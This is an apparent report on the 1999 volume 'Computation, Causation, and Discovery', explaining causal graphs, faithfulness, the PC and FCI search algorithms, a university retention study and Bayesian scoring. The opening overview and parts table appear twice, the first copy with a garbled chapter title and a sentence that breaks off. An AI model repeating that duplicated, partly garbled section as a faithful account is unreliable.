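# "Computation, Causation, and Discovery" (1999), edited by Clark Glymour and Gregory Cooper

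## What the book contains and the problem it addresses

*Computation, Causation, and Discovery* (1999) is a 552-page collection of papers on using computers to infer causes from data. Its editors are Clark Glymour, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Gregory Cooper, who works on medical computing at the University of Pittsburgh. AAAI Press, the imprint of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published it jointly with MIT Press.

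The publisher's description, which Murphy posted online before the book came out (*Glymour and Cooper's new book*, 1998), distinguishes two problems. Recognition and classification means using some features of a system to predict its other features. The publisher uses "causal discovery" to mean predicting how features will change if somebody intervenes on one of them. Examples include how total sales will respond to a new commission rate, whether older smokers will live longer if they cut down, and how a different scholarship formula will affect a college's dropout rate. A college may forecast next year's dropouts very well from who holds a scholarship and still not know what a new formula would do, because the old one may have picked out students who would have stayed anyway.

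From here on, causal discovery means inferring from data which variables cause which, a narrower sense than the publisher's. It doesn't include estimating the size of an effect whose direction is already assumed. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The two senses of causal discovery are closely connected because, once you know which variables cause which, a short formula lets you predict the effects of interventions.

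### The parts and their authors

| Part | Authors | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Cooper | An Overview of the Representation and Discovery of Causal Relationships Using Bayesian Networks |
| Causation, Representation and Prediction | Spirtes, Glymour, Scheines, Meek, Fienberg, Slate | Prediction and Experimental Design with Graphical Causal Models |
| | Pearl | Graphs, Structural Models, and Causality |
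| Search | Heckerman, Meek, Cooper | A Bayesian Approach to Causal Discovery |
| | Scheines, Glymour, Spirtes, Meek, Richardson | Truth is Among the Best Explanations |
| | Spirtes, Meek, Richardson | An algorithm for causal inference with latent variables and selection bias |
| | Richardson, Spirtes | Automated Discovery of Linear Feedback Models |
| Controversy Over Search | Robins, Wasserman | On the Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge |
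| | Glymour, Spirtes, Richardson | On the Possibility of the same |
| | Robins, Wasserman | Rejoinder |
| | Glymour, Spirtes, Richardson | Response to Rejoinder |

A part headed "Estimating Causal Effects" follows the one on the controversy. The book also includes applications in economics, physics, biology and educational research, according to the publisher's description. One of these, by Marek Druzdzel and Glymour, is about why universities lose students. Glymour lists it on his Carnegie Mellon page, *Clark Glymour*.

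The part on search contains most of the new methods. A computer is useful here because the number of possible causal structures grows quickly with the number of variables. Richard Scheines, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon and one of the contributors, counts them in a later survey (Scheines, in *Computation and Causation*). Two variables can stand in four causal arrangements: no link, an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or arrows both ways. Three variables allow 64 arrangements, nine allow about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, and including unmeasured causes makes the number infinite. In their chapter, Heckerman, Meek and Cooper rank candidate structures by their probability. The chapters from the Carnegie Mellon group rely mainly on tests of which variables are independent of which.

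### Where the contributors came from

The Carnegie Mellon work grew out of sociology and psychometrics. According to Glymour's *An Academic Biography*, it began with papers by two mathematical sociologists, Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner, which Glymour read while on leave from Princeton. In a few simple cases, Blalock and Costner could tell rival causal explanations apart by patterns in the data. Suppose $X$ affects $Y$, $Y$ affects $Z$, both effects are linear, and nothing else connects the three variables. Then the correlation of $X$ with $Z$ must equal the product of the correlations of $X$ with $Y$ and $Y$ with $Z$, however strong the two effects are. Glymour wondered whether an algorithm could find all such patterns in a data set and work out which causal explanations could account for them. He recruited three Pittsburgh graduate students, Kevin Kelly, Scheines and Peter Spirtes.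 Scheines remembers checking examples by hand with Glymour and getting a different answer each time, until Glymour suggested writing a program.

Computer scientists, meanwhile, arrived at similar diagrams while trying to reduce storage. A robot that reasons under uncertainty needs the probability of every combination of facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and others used graphs called Bayesian networks to record which facts are independent of each other, so that the robot could store far fewer numbers. Scheines's group came across these networks around 1988 and saw that their own linear models were a special case.

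The volume brought together philosophers with a background in linear models, Pearl, the Bayesian network researchers Cooper and David Heckerman, and two critics from statistics, James Robins (a biostatistician) and Larry Wasserman. They came from separate traditions, but I wouldn't overstate how separate those traditions were by 1999, given the acknowledgments of an earlier book.

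## What the book contains and the problem it addresses

*Computation, Causation, and Discovery* (1999) is a 552-page collection of papers on using computers to infer causes from data. Clark Glymour, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Gregory Cooper, who works on medical computing at the University of Pittsburgh, edited it. AAAI Press, the imprint of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published it jointly with MIT Press.

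The publisher's description, which Murphy posted online before the book came out (*Glymour and Cooper's new book*, 1998), separates two problems. Recognition and classification means using some features of a system to predict its other features. Causal discovery, in the publisher's sense, means predicting how features will change if somebody intervenes on one of them, such as how total sales will respond to a new commission rate, or how a different scholarship formula will affect a college's dropout rate. A college may forecast next year's dropouts very well from who holds a scholarship and still be unable to predict the effect of a new formula, because the old one may have picked out students who would have stayed anyway.

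From here on, this report uses "causal discovery" in a narrower sense than the publisher does, to mean inferring from data which variables cause which. This excludes estimating the size of an effect whose direction is already assumed. An intervention means setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The publisher's sense and the narrower one are closely connected because, once you know which variables cause which, you can use a short formula to predict the effects of interventions.

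### The parts and their authors

| Part | Authors | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Cooper | An Overview of the Representation and Discovery of Causal Relationships Using Bayesian Networks |
| Causation, Representation and Prediction | Spirtes, Glymour, Scheines, Meek, Fienberg, Slate | Prediction and Experimental Design with Graphical Causal Models |
| | Pearl | Graphs, Structural Models, and Causality |
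| Search | Heckerman, Meek, Cooper | A Bayesian Approach to Causal Discovery |
| | Scheines, Glymour, Spirtes, Meek, Richardson | Truth is Among the Best Explanations |
| | Spirtes, Meek, Richardson | An algorithm for causal inference with latent variables and selection bias |
| | Richardson, Spirtes | Automated Discovery of Linear Feedback Models |
| Controversy Over Search | Robins, Wasserman | On the Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge |
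| | Glymour, Spirtes, Richardson | On the Possibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge |
| | Robins, Wasserman | Rejoinder |
| | Glymour, Spirtes, Richardson | Response to Rejoinder |

A part headed "Estimating Causal Effects" follows the controversy. The book also includes applications in economics, physics, biology and educational research, according to the publisher's description. One of these, by Marek Druzdzel and Glymour, is about why universities lose students. Glymour lists it on his Carnegie Mellon page, *Clark Glymour*.

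The part on search addresses how to choose among causal structures, a task that calls for a computer because the number of possible structures grows so quickly with the number of variables. Scheines, one of the contributors, counts them in a later survey, *Computation and Causation*. Two variables have four possible causal arrangements: no link, an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or both. Three variables have 64, and nine have about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$. Allowing for unmeasured causes makes the number infinite. Heckerman, Meek and Cooper rank candidate structures by their probability, while the Carnegie Mellon group relies mainly on tests of which variables are independent of each other.

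### Where the contributors came from

The Carnegie Mellon work grew out of sociology and psychometrics. Glymour recalls in *An Academic Biography* that it began with papers by two mathematical sociologists, Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner, who used patterns in data to tell rival causal explanations apart in a few simple cases. Suppose $X$ affects $Y$, $Y$ affects $Z$, both effects are linear, and nothing else connects the three. Then the correlation of $X$ with $Z$ must equal the product of the correlations of $X$ with $Y$ and of $Y$ with $Z$, however strong the two effects are. Glymour wondered whether an algorithm could find all such patterns in a body of data and work out which explanations could account for them. He recruited three Pittsburgh graduate students, Kevin Kelly, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes. Scheines remembers that he and Glymour checked examples by hand and got a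 different answer each time, until Glymour suggested writing a program.

Computer scientists arrived at similar diagrams while working on a storage problem. A robot that reasons under uncertainty must store the probability of every combination of facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, was among those who used graphs to record which facts are independent of each other, so that the robot could store far fewer numbers. These graphs, together with their probabilities, are called Bayesian networks. Scheines's group came across them around 1988 and saw that their own linear models were a special case.

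The volume combined these two traditions with work by the Bayesian network researchers Cooper and David Heckerman and by two critics from statistics, the biostatistician James Robins and Larry Wasserman. These groups already had ties by 1999. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines thanked Pearl for correspondence and Cooper for data and Bayesian algorithms. They also thanked the statisticians Stephen Fienberg and Elizabeth Slate, who are co-authors in the collection. Wasserman worked in Carnegie Mellon's own statistics department.

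### Its place among the other books

The collection is easy to confuse with *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993) because the two books share authors and much of their theory. The 1993 book is one group's treatise, with axioms, theorems, algorithms and a computer program, TETRAD II. According to its preface, no existing discipline fits the work. Glymour's report of almost 7,000 citations and hostile critics in several disciplines refers to that book. Pearl's *Causality* (2000) likewise presents one author's system. Scheines recommends it as the clearest on the difference between observing a variable and manipulating it.

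Some of the collection's ideas had appeared earlier. According to Scheines, its second chapter reprints work from 1989. The collection was also not the first to include critics. *Causality in Crisis?* (1997), edited by Vaughn McKim and Stephen Turner, had already published a reply, a rejoinder and a critical appraisal of causal discovery algorithms, along with *Searching for Causal Relations in Economic Statistics*.

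Scheines recommends both collections for bringing together important writers who disagree and "are not afraid to say so". That fairly describes the third part of the 1999 volume, though Scheines co-wrote two of the volume's chapters. Outsiders commented less on the volume than on the research programme behind it. A reviewer of Glymour's 2001 book on psychology (*Book review*) described the programme as the work of "a small group of philosophers, statisticians, and computer scientists". The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had argued for a decade that the ideas behind the group's first methods could not work, and Glymour (1999) answered her in *Synthese*.

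### Causal graphs and the effect of an intervention

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. It is acyclic if no path of arrows returns to its start. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the diagram. Scheines explains direct causation through manipulation. $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if, with the other variables held fixed, two different settings of $X$ give $Y$ different probabilities. He admits that this is circular as a definition, because manipulating something means causing it to change, but he prefers it to the philosophical alternatives because it captures the asymmetry of cause and effect.

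Take his example of a chain, exposure → infection → symptoms, with each variable either yes or no. The rules of probability always allow

$$P(E, I, S) = P(E)\,P(I \mid E)\,P(S \mid E, I),$$

which takes seven numbers to write down: one for $E$, two for $I$, four for $S$. If the chain is right, exposure tells you nothing more about symptoms once you know about infection, so the last factor shrinks to $P(S \mid I)$ and five numbers will do. For a chain of 20 such variables the saving is from 1,048,575 numbers to 39. In general, with "parents" meaning direct causes,

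$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents}(v_i)).$$

So far this is bookkeeping, and the arrows need not mean anything causal. The causal reading comes in with interventions. If somebody sets the variable $X$ to the value $x$, then $X$ no longer depends on its parents, so its factor drops out of the product:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid \text{set } X = x) = \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid \text{parents}(v_i)),$$

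for combinations in which $X$ has the value $x$, and zero for all others. In the diagram, this amounts to erasing every arrow into $X$. Both chapters in the part on representation and prediction deal with this operation. Scheines credits his own group with the first coherent statement, in 1989, and the economist Trygve Haavelmo with anticipating it in 1943.

His example is a public health campaign that hands out soap. Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so stained fingers and cancer are correlated. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30% of people smoke, that 80% of smokers and 10% of others have stained fingers, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of others get cancer. The cancer rate is then 8.0% among people with stained fingers and 1.8% among people with clean fingers. Someone who took this association to be causal would expect the overall rate to fall to 1.8% if everyone washed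 the stains off.

The graph is stains ← smoking → cancer, and the joint probability is $P(\text{smoking})\,P(\text{stains} \mid \text{smoking})\,P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoking})$. Setting stains to "no" deletes the middle factor. The remaining factors give a cancer rate of $0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 3.7\%$, the same as before the campaign.

The formula assumes that the intervention directly changes only one factor. A soap that itself caused cancer would change a second, so the calculation would be wrong.

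### The causal Markov condition

The product formula depends on the causal Markov condition, which is the assumption that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. For example, symptoms are independent of exposure given infection, and stains are independent of cancer given smoking.

Spirtes and colleagues prove that the condition must hold if each variable is fixed by its causes, possibly including some unlisted ones that affect only that variable, and the outermost causes are independent of each other. As further support, they note that people who diagnose faults in cars and circuits rely on it all the time. The condition applies only to a set of variables that leaves out no common cause. A latent common cause, meaning an unmeasured variable that affects two or more measured ones, can make measured variables depend on each other even when no arrow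 connects them.

Many apparent counterexamples are of this kind. The statistician G. Udny Yule gave one in 1903. In his example, half of all fathers and half of all sons have some trait, as do a tenth of all mothers and a tenth of all daughters, and there is no inheritance in either line. When the two records are pooled in equal parts, 43% of the children of parents with the trait also have it, against 30% of children overall. The trait looks heritable because the pooled record leaves out sex, the common cause.

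The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected to the condition with an example of colliding billiard balls. Even if you know that a collision happened, learning that one ball dropped into its pocket gives you information about the other. Spirtes and colleagues reply that "a collision happened" is too coarse a description of the cause, and that the balls' outcomes would be independent given the exact momentum of the cue ball. That seems right for billiards. Because one can always postulate a finer description, this kind of reply could make the condition impossible to refute, but they accept that in some quantum-mechanical systems the condition is, as far as anyone knows, false.

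### Faithfulness

The Markov condition specifies which variables must be independent, given a graph. Discovery requires inferring the graph from data, and the condition is too weak for that. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independencies, so it is compatible with any data.

The further assumption, faithfulness, is that the only independencies in the population are those the causal graph implies, and that none comes from effects that happen to cancel. Scheines uses taxes to show what it excludes. A higher tax rate raises revenue directly, but it also depresses economic activity, which lowers revenue. If the direct effect is $+0.6$, the effect of the rate on activity is $-0.8$ and the effect of activity on revenue is $+0.75$, then the indirect effect is $-0.8 \times 0.75 = -0.6$ and the total effect is zero. The tax rate is then uncorrelated with revenue although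 it affects revenue by two routes, so anyone who assumes faithfulness will get this case wrong.

The obvious defence of the assumption is that it fails only when the numbers match exactly. If 0.75 were 0.74, the correlation would return, though it would be so small that detecting it would take an enormous sample. Spirtes and colleagues add that social scientists' published models nearly always satisfy the assumption, and that other researchers count an exception against the model. This is evidence of what modellers expect, but weaker evidence of how the world works. Scheines calls the assumption "by no means uncontroversial", and the exchange with Robins and Wasserman centres on it.

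### What independencies can distinguish

Even with both assumptions, observational data cannot distinguish some graphs, such as A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. The first factorises as $P(A)P(B \mid A)P(C \mid B)$. Since $P(A)P(B \mid A)$ and $P(B)P(A \mid B)$ both equal the joint probability of $A$ and $B$, this can be rewritten as $P(B)P(A \mid B)P(C \mid B)$, the factorisation of the fork A ← B → C. Replacing $P(B)P(C \mid B)$ with $P(C)P(B \mid C)$ then gives the factorisation of the reversed chain. The three graphs can therefore produce exactly the same distributions. In all three, $A$ and $C$ depend on each other and become independent given $B$.

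More data of the same sort will not distinguish the three graphs, even though setting $A$ changes $C$ in the first graph but not in the other two.

In the graph A → B ← C, by contrast, $B$ is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the same path point into it. The factorisation is $P(A)P(C)P(B \mid A, C)$, so $A$ and $C$ are independent but become dependent once you know $B$. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and rings a bell if at least one lands heads. The two results are independent. But if you hear the bell, the chance that the first coin landed heads is two in three, and if you then learn that the second landed tails, the first must have landed heads.

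Pearl and his student Thomas Verma turned this into a general rule, which they called d-separation, for reading independencies off a graph. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain or fork blocks that path. A collider blocks its path unless you condition on it or one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent.

A Markov equivalence class is the set of acyclic graphs that imply exactly the same independencies. With three variables there are 25 acyclic graphs, in 11 classes. Each of the three possible colliders is the only graph in its class, and these are the only graphs whose independencies determine the direction of any arrow.

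More variables allow stronger conclusions. Scheines gives a case with four variables, $Z_1$, $Z_2$, $X$ and $Y$. Suppose that $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent, that each is independent of $Y$ given $X$, and that no other independencies hold. Since $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent of each other but both connected to $X$, both connections must point into $X$, making it a collider. If the link between $X$ and $Y$ also pointed into $X$, then $X$ would be a collider between $Z_1$ and $Y$, and conditioning on $X$ would make $Z_1$ and $Y$ dependent. But they are independent given $X$, so the arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$. The same argument rules out a latent common cause of $X$ and $Y$, since that would also put an arrow into $X$. Given the Markov condition and faithfulness, these three independencies establish that $X$ causes $Y$, without an experiment or the assumption that every common cause was measured.

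## Finding causal structure with independence tests

Scheines's four-variable argument that $X$ causes $Y$ took three independencies as given. Someone with a real data set has to find the independencies first, and may have dozens of variables. Constraint-based search runs a series of independence tests on the data and returns the causal graphs that fit the results.

### The PC algorithm

The standard version is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, no feedback and no latent common causes. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues, in *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, give steps that come to this:

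1. Choose the variables and a test of conditional independence.
2. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
3. For each joined pair, look for a set of other variables given which the two are independent. Try the empty set, then single variables, then pairs, and so on. If a set works, delete the edge and record the set.
4. Find every triple $X - Y - Z$ with no edge between $X$ and $Z$. If $Y$ is not in the set recorded for $X$ and $Z$, make it a collider, $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$.
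5. Direct any remaining edge whose other direction would create a new collider or a cycle.
6. Report the result, with some edges possibly still undirected, as a Markov equivalence class.

An earlier version tried every set in step 3, which for eight variables means 64 sets for each of 28 pairs. PC tries only sets of variables that still have an edge to one of the pair. These sets are enough because two variables with no arrow between them are independent given the direct causes of one of them, and a variable keeps its edges to its direct causes unless a test gives the wrong result.

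Drużdżel, in *Learning Bayesian Networks and Causal Discovery*, works through a case with four variables and the true arrows A → C, B → C, B → D and C → D. PC starts with all six possible edges. It deletes A–B because A and B are independent, and A–D because A and D are independent given B and C. C was not needed to separate A from B, so C becomes a collider, A → C ← B. C is in the set that separates A from D, so the next arrow must be C → D, as in Scheines's example. D → B would complete a cycle, so the last arrow must be B → D, and PC has recovered every arrow.

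With normally distributed variables and linear effects, the usual test uses partial correlations. The correlation of $x$ and $y$ with $w$ held fixed is

$$r_{xy \cdot w} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xw}\,r_{yw}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xw}^2)(1 - r_{yw}^2)}},$$

and the test statistic is $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\,\sqrt{n-k-3}$, for $n$ cases and $k$ variables held fixed. At the 0.05 level, PC keeps the edge if $|z|$ exceeds 1.96 for every set it tries and deletes it otherwise.

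PC uses significance tests in an odd way, treating a failure to find dependence as a finding of independence. A small sample therefore loses edges just because the test has little power. The significance level also isn't an error rate for the graph, since PC runs many tests without adjusting for their number. Spirtes and colleagues treat the level as a setting that guides the search, and usually run several levels to see which features stay the same. Drużdżel's rule of thumb is to trust the edges that remain at a low level and the missing edges that are still missing at a high one.

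Errors spread because each step uses the results of earlier ones. A wrongly deleted edge removes a variable from later conditioning sets. It also creates new triples that step 4 may wrongly mark as colliders, and step 5 then directs other edges to agree with them. Directions should therefore be less reliable than edges, and simulations support this. *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables* (Spirtes, 1991) reports tests on sparse linear systems with several thousand cases. PC got fewer than 2% of edges wrong, but about 20% of arrowheads were false additions.

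The Carnegie Mellon group put these procedures into its TETRAD II program. *Available Technology for Discovering Causal Models, Building Bayes Nets, and Selecting Predictors* (Glymour 1995) describes a trial on simulated records from ALARM, a medical network with 37 variables and 46 edges. With 2,000 or 10,000 records, the program made two or three mistakes about edges and four or five about directions. Another trial used 20 simulated data sets, each with five candidate causes of an outcome. Linear regression gave significant coefficients to four of the five every time, though only two could be causes. TETRAD II found the right edges to the outcome in all 20 data sets and directed 94% of them correctly. Trials like these use data simulated to satisfy the procedures' assumptions.

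### Why universities lose students

Druzdzel and Glymour's chapter on student retention, one of the collection's applied chapters, takes up a harder case. In an earlier paper, *What Do College Ranking Data Tell Us About Student Retention* (1995), they ran TETRAD II on data that *U.S. News and World Report* had collected on 204 American research universities. They chose eight of more than 100 variables because the tests lose power as the number of variables grows. From the 1993 data, they dropped 31 universities with missing values and 14 that looked like outliers, which left 159.

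They also gave the program a time order for the eight variables. Spending per student, the student–teacher ratio and faculty salary came first, then the rejection rate and the share of admitted students who enrol, then test scores and high school class standing, and finally the graduation rate. They did not assume that these variables included every common cause.

Their paper prints the full correlation matrix, so anyone can redo the tests. Spending and graduation correlate at 0.5455, spending and test scores at 0.6732, and test scores and graduation at 0.7403. With test scores held fixed,

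$$\frac{0.5455 - 0.6732 \times 0.7403}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.6732^2)(1 - 0.7403^2)}} \approx 0.09,$$

which gives $z \approx 1.2$. The same calculation for all six of the other variables gives:

| Variable | Correlation with graduation | With test scores held fixed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per student | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Student–teacher ratio | −0.39 | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| Rejection rate | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
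| Share from top tenth of high school class | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Faculty salary | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| Share of admitted students who enrol | −0.42 | −0.32 | under 0.0001 |

The tests remove the first four edges to graduation at every significance level that Druzdzel and Glymour tried (0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01). The edge from faculty salary is less clear. When the share who enrol is held fixed as well as test scores, salary's correlation with graduation falls to 0.18, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the edge should stay at the 0.05 level and be removed at 0.01. That agrees with their graphs, in which the program joined salary and graduation through a latent common cause at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

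Druzdzel and Glymour write that graduation is independent of all the remaining variables given test scores. The matrix contradicts this for salary and the share who enrol. The share who enrol still correlates with graduation at −0.22 when test scores and salary are fixed (p about 0.006). It was also significant in their own regression, which they ran "purely as an academic exercise".

A search can still delete this edge. With only salary held fixed, the correlation is −0.15 and the p-value is 0.07, which counts as independence at the 0.05 and 0.01 levels. At 0.01, the search can then delete the edge between salary and graduation by holding test scores and the share who enrol fixed. This leaves test scores as graduation's only neighbour, even though the direct tests reject this structure for both variables.

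The link between test scores and graduation is much more robust. It appeared in almost all the graphs, with or without the time order, and again among the 50 top-ranked universities. In the 1993 data, a university whose average score was one point higher on the paper's combined scale graduated about 1.9 percentage points more of its students, and test scores accounted for 54.5% of the variance in graduation rates.

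Druzdzel and Glymour advise universities to become more selective if they want to keep more students. They think changing salaries, spending or the student–teacher ratio should have no direct short-term effect on retention. They recommend that a university first check the pattern against its own records.

Averages across universities are a reasonable place to start, since the advice is about a university's average. But a university can't set its average test score directly. It might recruit at richer schools, pay high scorers to come or admit fewer people, and each of these changes something else. Students' finances are not among the eight variables, although the figures count people who left for lack of money. If students from richer families score higher and run out of money less often, admitting high scorers from poorer families would help less than the regression predicts. The advice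 also can't work for every university at once, because they compete for the same applicants.

The search offers some evidence against such a common cause. If family income raised both scores and graduation, scores would be a collider, and holding them fixed should make spending and graduation negatively correlated. Instead, they are roughly uncorrelated. But a real benefit from spending would push the correlation back up, so both effects could be present even when the correlation is near zero. The faithfulness assumption rules out only an exact cancellation, and with 159 universities, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.09 runs from −0.06 to 0.25.

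Glymour (1998) says in *What Went Wrong?* that the prediction "was confirmed at Carnegie Mellon University". He gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

### Latent common causes and selected samples

The university study needed a search that allows for latent common causes, because PC is unreliable when they exist. An edge that remains after every test may join two variables that don't affect each other. Two variables may also be separable only by a set that includes variables with no edge to either, and PC doesn't test such sets.

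The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, addresses both problems. It starts, as *Online Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) describes, with a circle at both ends of every edge, meaning "undetermined". It then deletes edges by testing, with an extra round for the sets that PC would miss, and replaces circles where the results allow. If no selection is at work, the marks mean:

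| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other; they have a latent common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, they may have a latent common cause, or both |
| A o–o B | The tests leave the relation open |

Independence tests can sometimes justify a double-headed arrow. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson give an example with four variables in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (a 1995 conference paper). A is independent of C and D, D is independent of A and B, and the surviving edges form the line A – B – C – D. A and C are independent without holding B fixed, so B is a collider and the edge between B and C has an arrowhead at B. B and D are independent without holding C fixed, so C is also a collider and the same edge has an arrowhead at C. The two arrowheads mean that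 neither B nor C causes the other. No acyclic graph of the four variables alone fits, so something unmeasured must account for the dependence between B and C.

FCI dates from the 1993 book. In their chapter for the collection, Spirtes, Meek and Richardson also deal with selection bias, which arises when the variables under study affect who gets into the sample. Suppose two unrelated traits both make people more likely to answer a questionnaire. Among those who answer, the traits will be correlated, however large the sample. The conference paper represents this with a variable $S$ that equals 1 for everyone recorded, so every test on the sample is conditional on $S = 1$. FCI can run as before, but some of its marks now mean less. A → B still means that A causes B, and A ↔ B still means that neither causes the other, but A ↔ B no longer implies that they have a latent common cause.

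To extend these conclusions to people outside the sample, Spirtes and colleagues assume that the causal graph is the same for everyone. This assumption fails if, for example, a drug affects survival only in women, since the graph for a sample of men will have no arrow from drug to survival.

Allowing for latent causes can change the predicted size of an effect as well as the arrows in the causal graph. In their survey, Spirtes and colleagues apply PC and FCI to data on 10,318 Wisconsin high school seniors. From PC's output, they predict that 9.5% would plan on college if all had little parental encouragement, and 48.4% if all had a lot. From FCI's output, they predict 6.3% and 57.2%. The effect is large either way, and in this case the FCI prediction doesn't depend on having measured every common cause.

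FCI also tends to draw too many arrowheads. Glymour tried it on scores from a US military aptitude test, where the true structure was known because the overall score was a weighted sum of some of its component tests. The program joined exactly the right three of seven candidate tests to the overall score, but it drew all three edges as double-headed arrows, which wrongly implies that the components don't affect the total. Glymour got the right answer by trusting the edges and discounting the arrowheads, which was sensible given the simulation results.

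The extra generality requires more computation. In the worst case, FCI's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if each has only a few neighbours. The conference paper reports running it on up to 100 variables when the true graph was sparse. In *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, Richardson and colleagues (2011) found FCI infeasible for large graphs and proposed a much faster variant, RFCI.

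### Feedback

So far every graph has been acyclic, which rules out feedback. Spirtes, Scheines and colleagues, in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a bicycle on which pedalling turns the wheel and turning the wheel moves the pedals. Druzdzel and Glymour set feedback aside on the grounds that a university's image takes decades to affect its intake. In economics, feedback is often too fast to set aside for that reason. The 1993 book listed feedback among its open problems, and Richardson and Spirtes address the linear case in their chapter.

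The difficulty is that the causal Markov condition fails. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are independent, and that $X$ and $Y$ affect each other and settle at values satisfying

$$X = aA + cY + e_X, \qquad Y = bB + dX + e_Y,$$

with independent error terms. The direct causes of $X$ are $A$ and $Y$. The condition would make $X$ independent of $B$ given those two, but it isn't, because $Y$ is a collider between $B$ and $X$.

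Spirtes and colleagues credit Spirtes with proving that a version of Pearl and Verma's d-separation rule still holds for linear systems with feedback, and Richardson with a PC-style search that finds the right class of graphs in the large-sample limit. In the example, the rule implies that $A$ and $B$ are independent and stay independent when $X$ and $Y$ are both held fixed. The second independence also follows from the algebra, because once $X$ and $Y$ are fixed, the first equation involves only $A$ and the second only $B$. PC would delete the edge between $A$ and $B$ on its first test, and then make $X$ and $Y$ colliders between them. An acyclic graph with those colliders implies that $A$ and $B$ become dependent when $X$ and $Y$ are held fixed. A search can therefore detect the feedback from the data, but only if it also tests whether $A$ and $B$ are independent with $X$ and $Y$ fixed.

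### How the methods do on real data

The best checks compare a search's results with a later experiment. The survey describes 45 samples of *Spartina*, a salt-marsh grass, with 14 measurements of soil and chemistry for each. Different regression methods had selected different variables as important for growth. PC selected only acidity, at each of three significance levels. In a greenhouse experiment on the same species, salinity made little difference at pH 4 and pH 8 but did matter at pH 6. Almost all the wild samples came from the acid or alkaline extremes, so PC's result was right for the conditions the data covered but would have been wrong at intermediate pH.

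An online course at Carnegie Mellon provided another check. FCI's output from the 2002 class suggested that printing out the text kept students from doing the interactive exercises, and that doing the exercises raised their final marks. In 2003 the teachers told students this. Printing fell, use of the exercises rose, and FCI's graph for the new class matched what one would expect after such an intervention. This is encouraging, though the teachers did not randomly assign students to get the advice.

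The same survey includes failures. On records of 398 cars, PC wrongly identified fuel economy as a cause of weight and horsepower. A later variant, kPC, combines PC with tests that allow for curved relationships, and it got the directions right. On a questionnaire about exam nerves, where a few unmeasured traits drive all the answers, FCI's output would be correct but useless, because it would leave every pair of questions joined and every edge undetermined.

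Researchers are still extending the theory. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) cites the 1999 chapter on FCI and concerns which causal effects can be worked out from the kind of graph FCI produces when the sample is selected. Such results help only if the graph is right. The successes with the marsh grass and the online course don't establish how often searches on real data get it right, because the methods' inventors chose which cases to report.

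## Choosing among causal graphs by Bayesian scoring

PC makes a yes-or-no decision at every independence test, and one wrong decision can cause others. Bayesian scoring instead ranks whole graphs by their probability given the data and some prior assumptions. Heckerman, Meek and Cooper set out this approach in their chapter and compare it with independence testing.

You start with a prior probability for each graph $G$. For each graph you also need a prior over its parameters, meaning the conditional probabilities that go with its arrows. You then work out how probable the data $D$ are under each graph, averaging over the parameters, and apply Bayes' theorem:

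$$P(G \mid D) = \frac{P(G)\,P(D \mid G)}{P(D)}.$$

$P(D)$ is the same for every graph, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

### The Cooper–Herskovits formula

The hard part is $P(D \mid G)$. For variables with a finite number of values, Cooper and Herskovits (1992), in *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data*, derived an exact formula. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, gives a version equivalent to

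$$P(D \mid G) = \prod_{i,\,j} \frac{\prod_k \alpha_{ijk}^{(N_{ijk})}}{\alpha_{ij}^{(N_{ij})}}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n$ variables, $j$ over the $q_i$ combinations of values that the direct causes of variable $i$ can take, and $k$ over the $r_i$ values of variable $i$ itself. $N_{ijk}$ is the number of cases in which variable $i$ has its $k$th value while its causes have their $j$th combination, and $N_{ij}$ is its sum over $k$. The $\alpha_{ijk}$ describe the prior and work like counts of imaginary earlier cases, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is their sum over $k$. A bracketed exponent denotes a rising product, so $a^{(m)}$ means the product of $m$ factors $a(a+1)\cdots(a+m-1)$, or 1 if $m$ is zero.

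The formula assumes that no values are missing, that learning one set of conditional probabilities gives no information about the others, and that each set has a Dirichlet prior with the $\alpha$s as its parameters.

Take ten observations of two yes-or-no variables:

| | Y yes | Y no |
|---|---|---|
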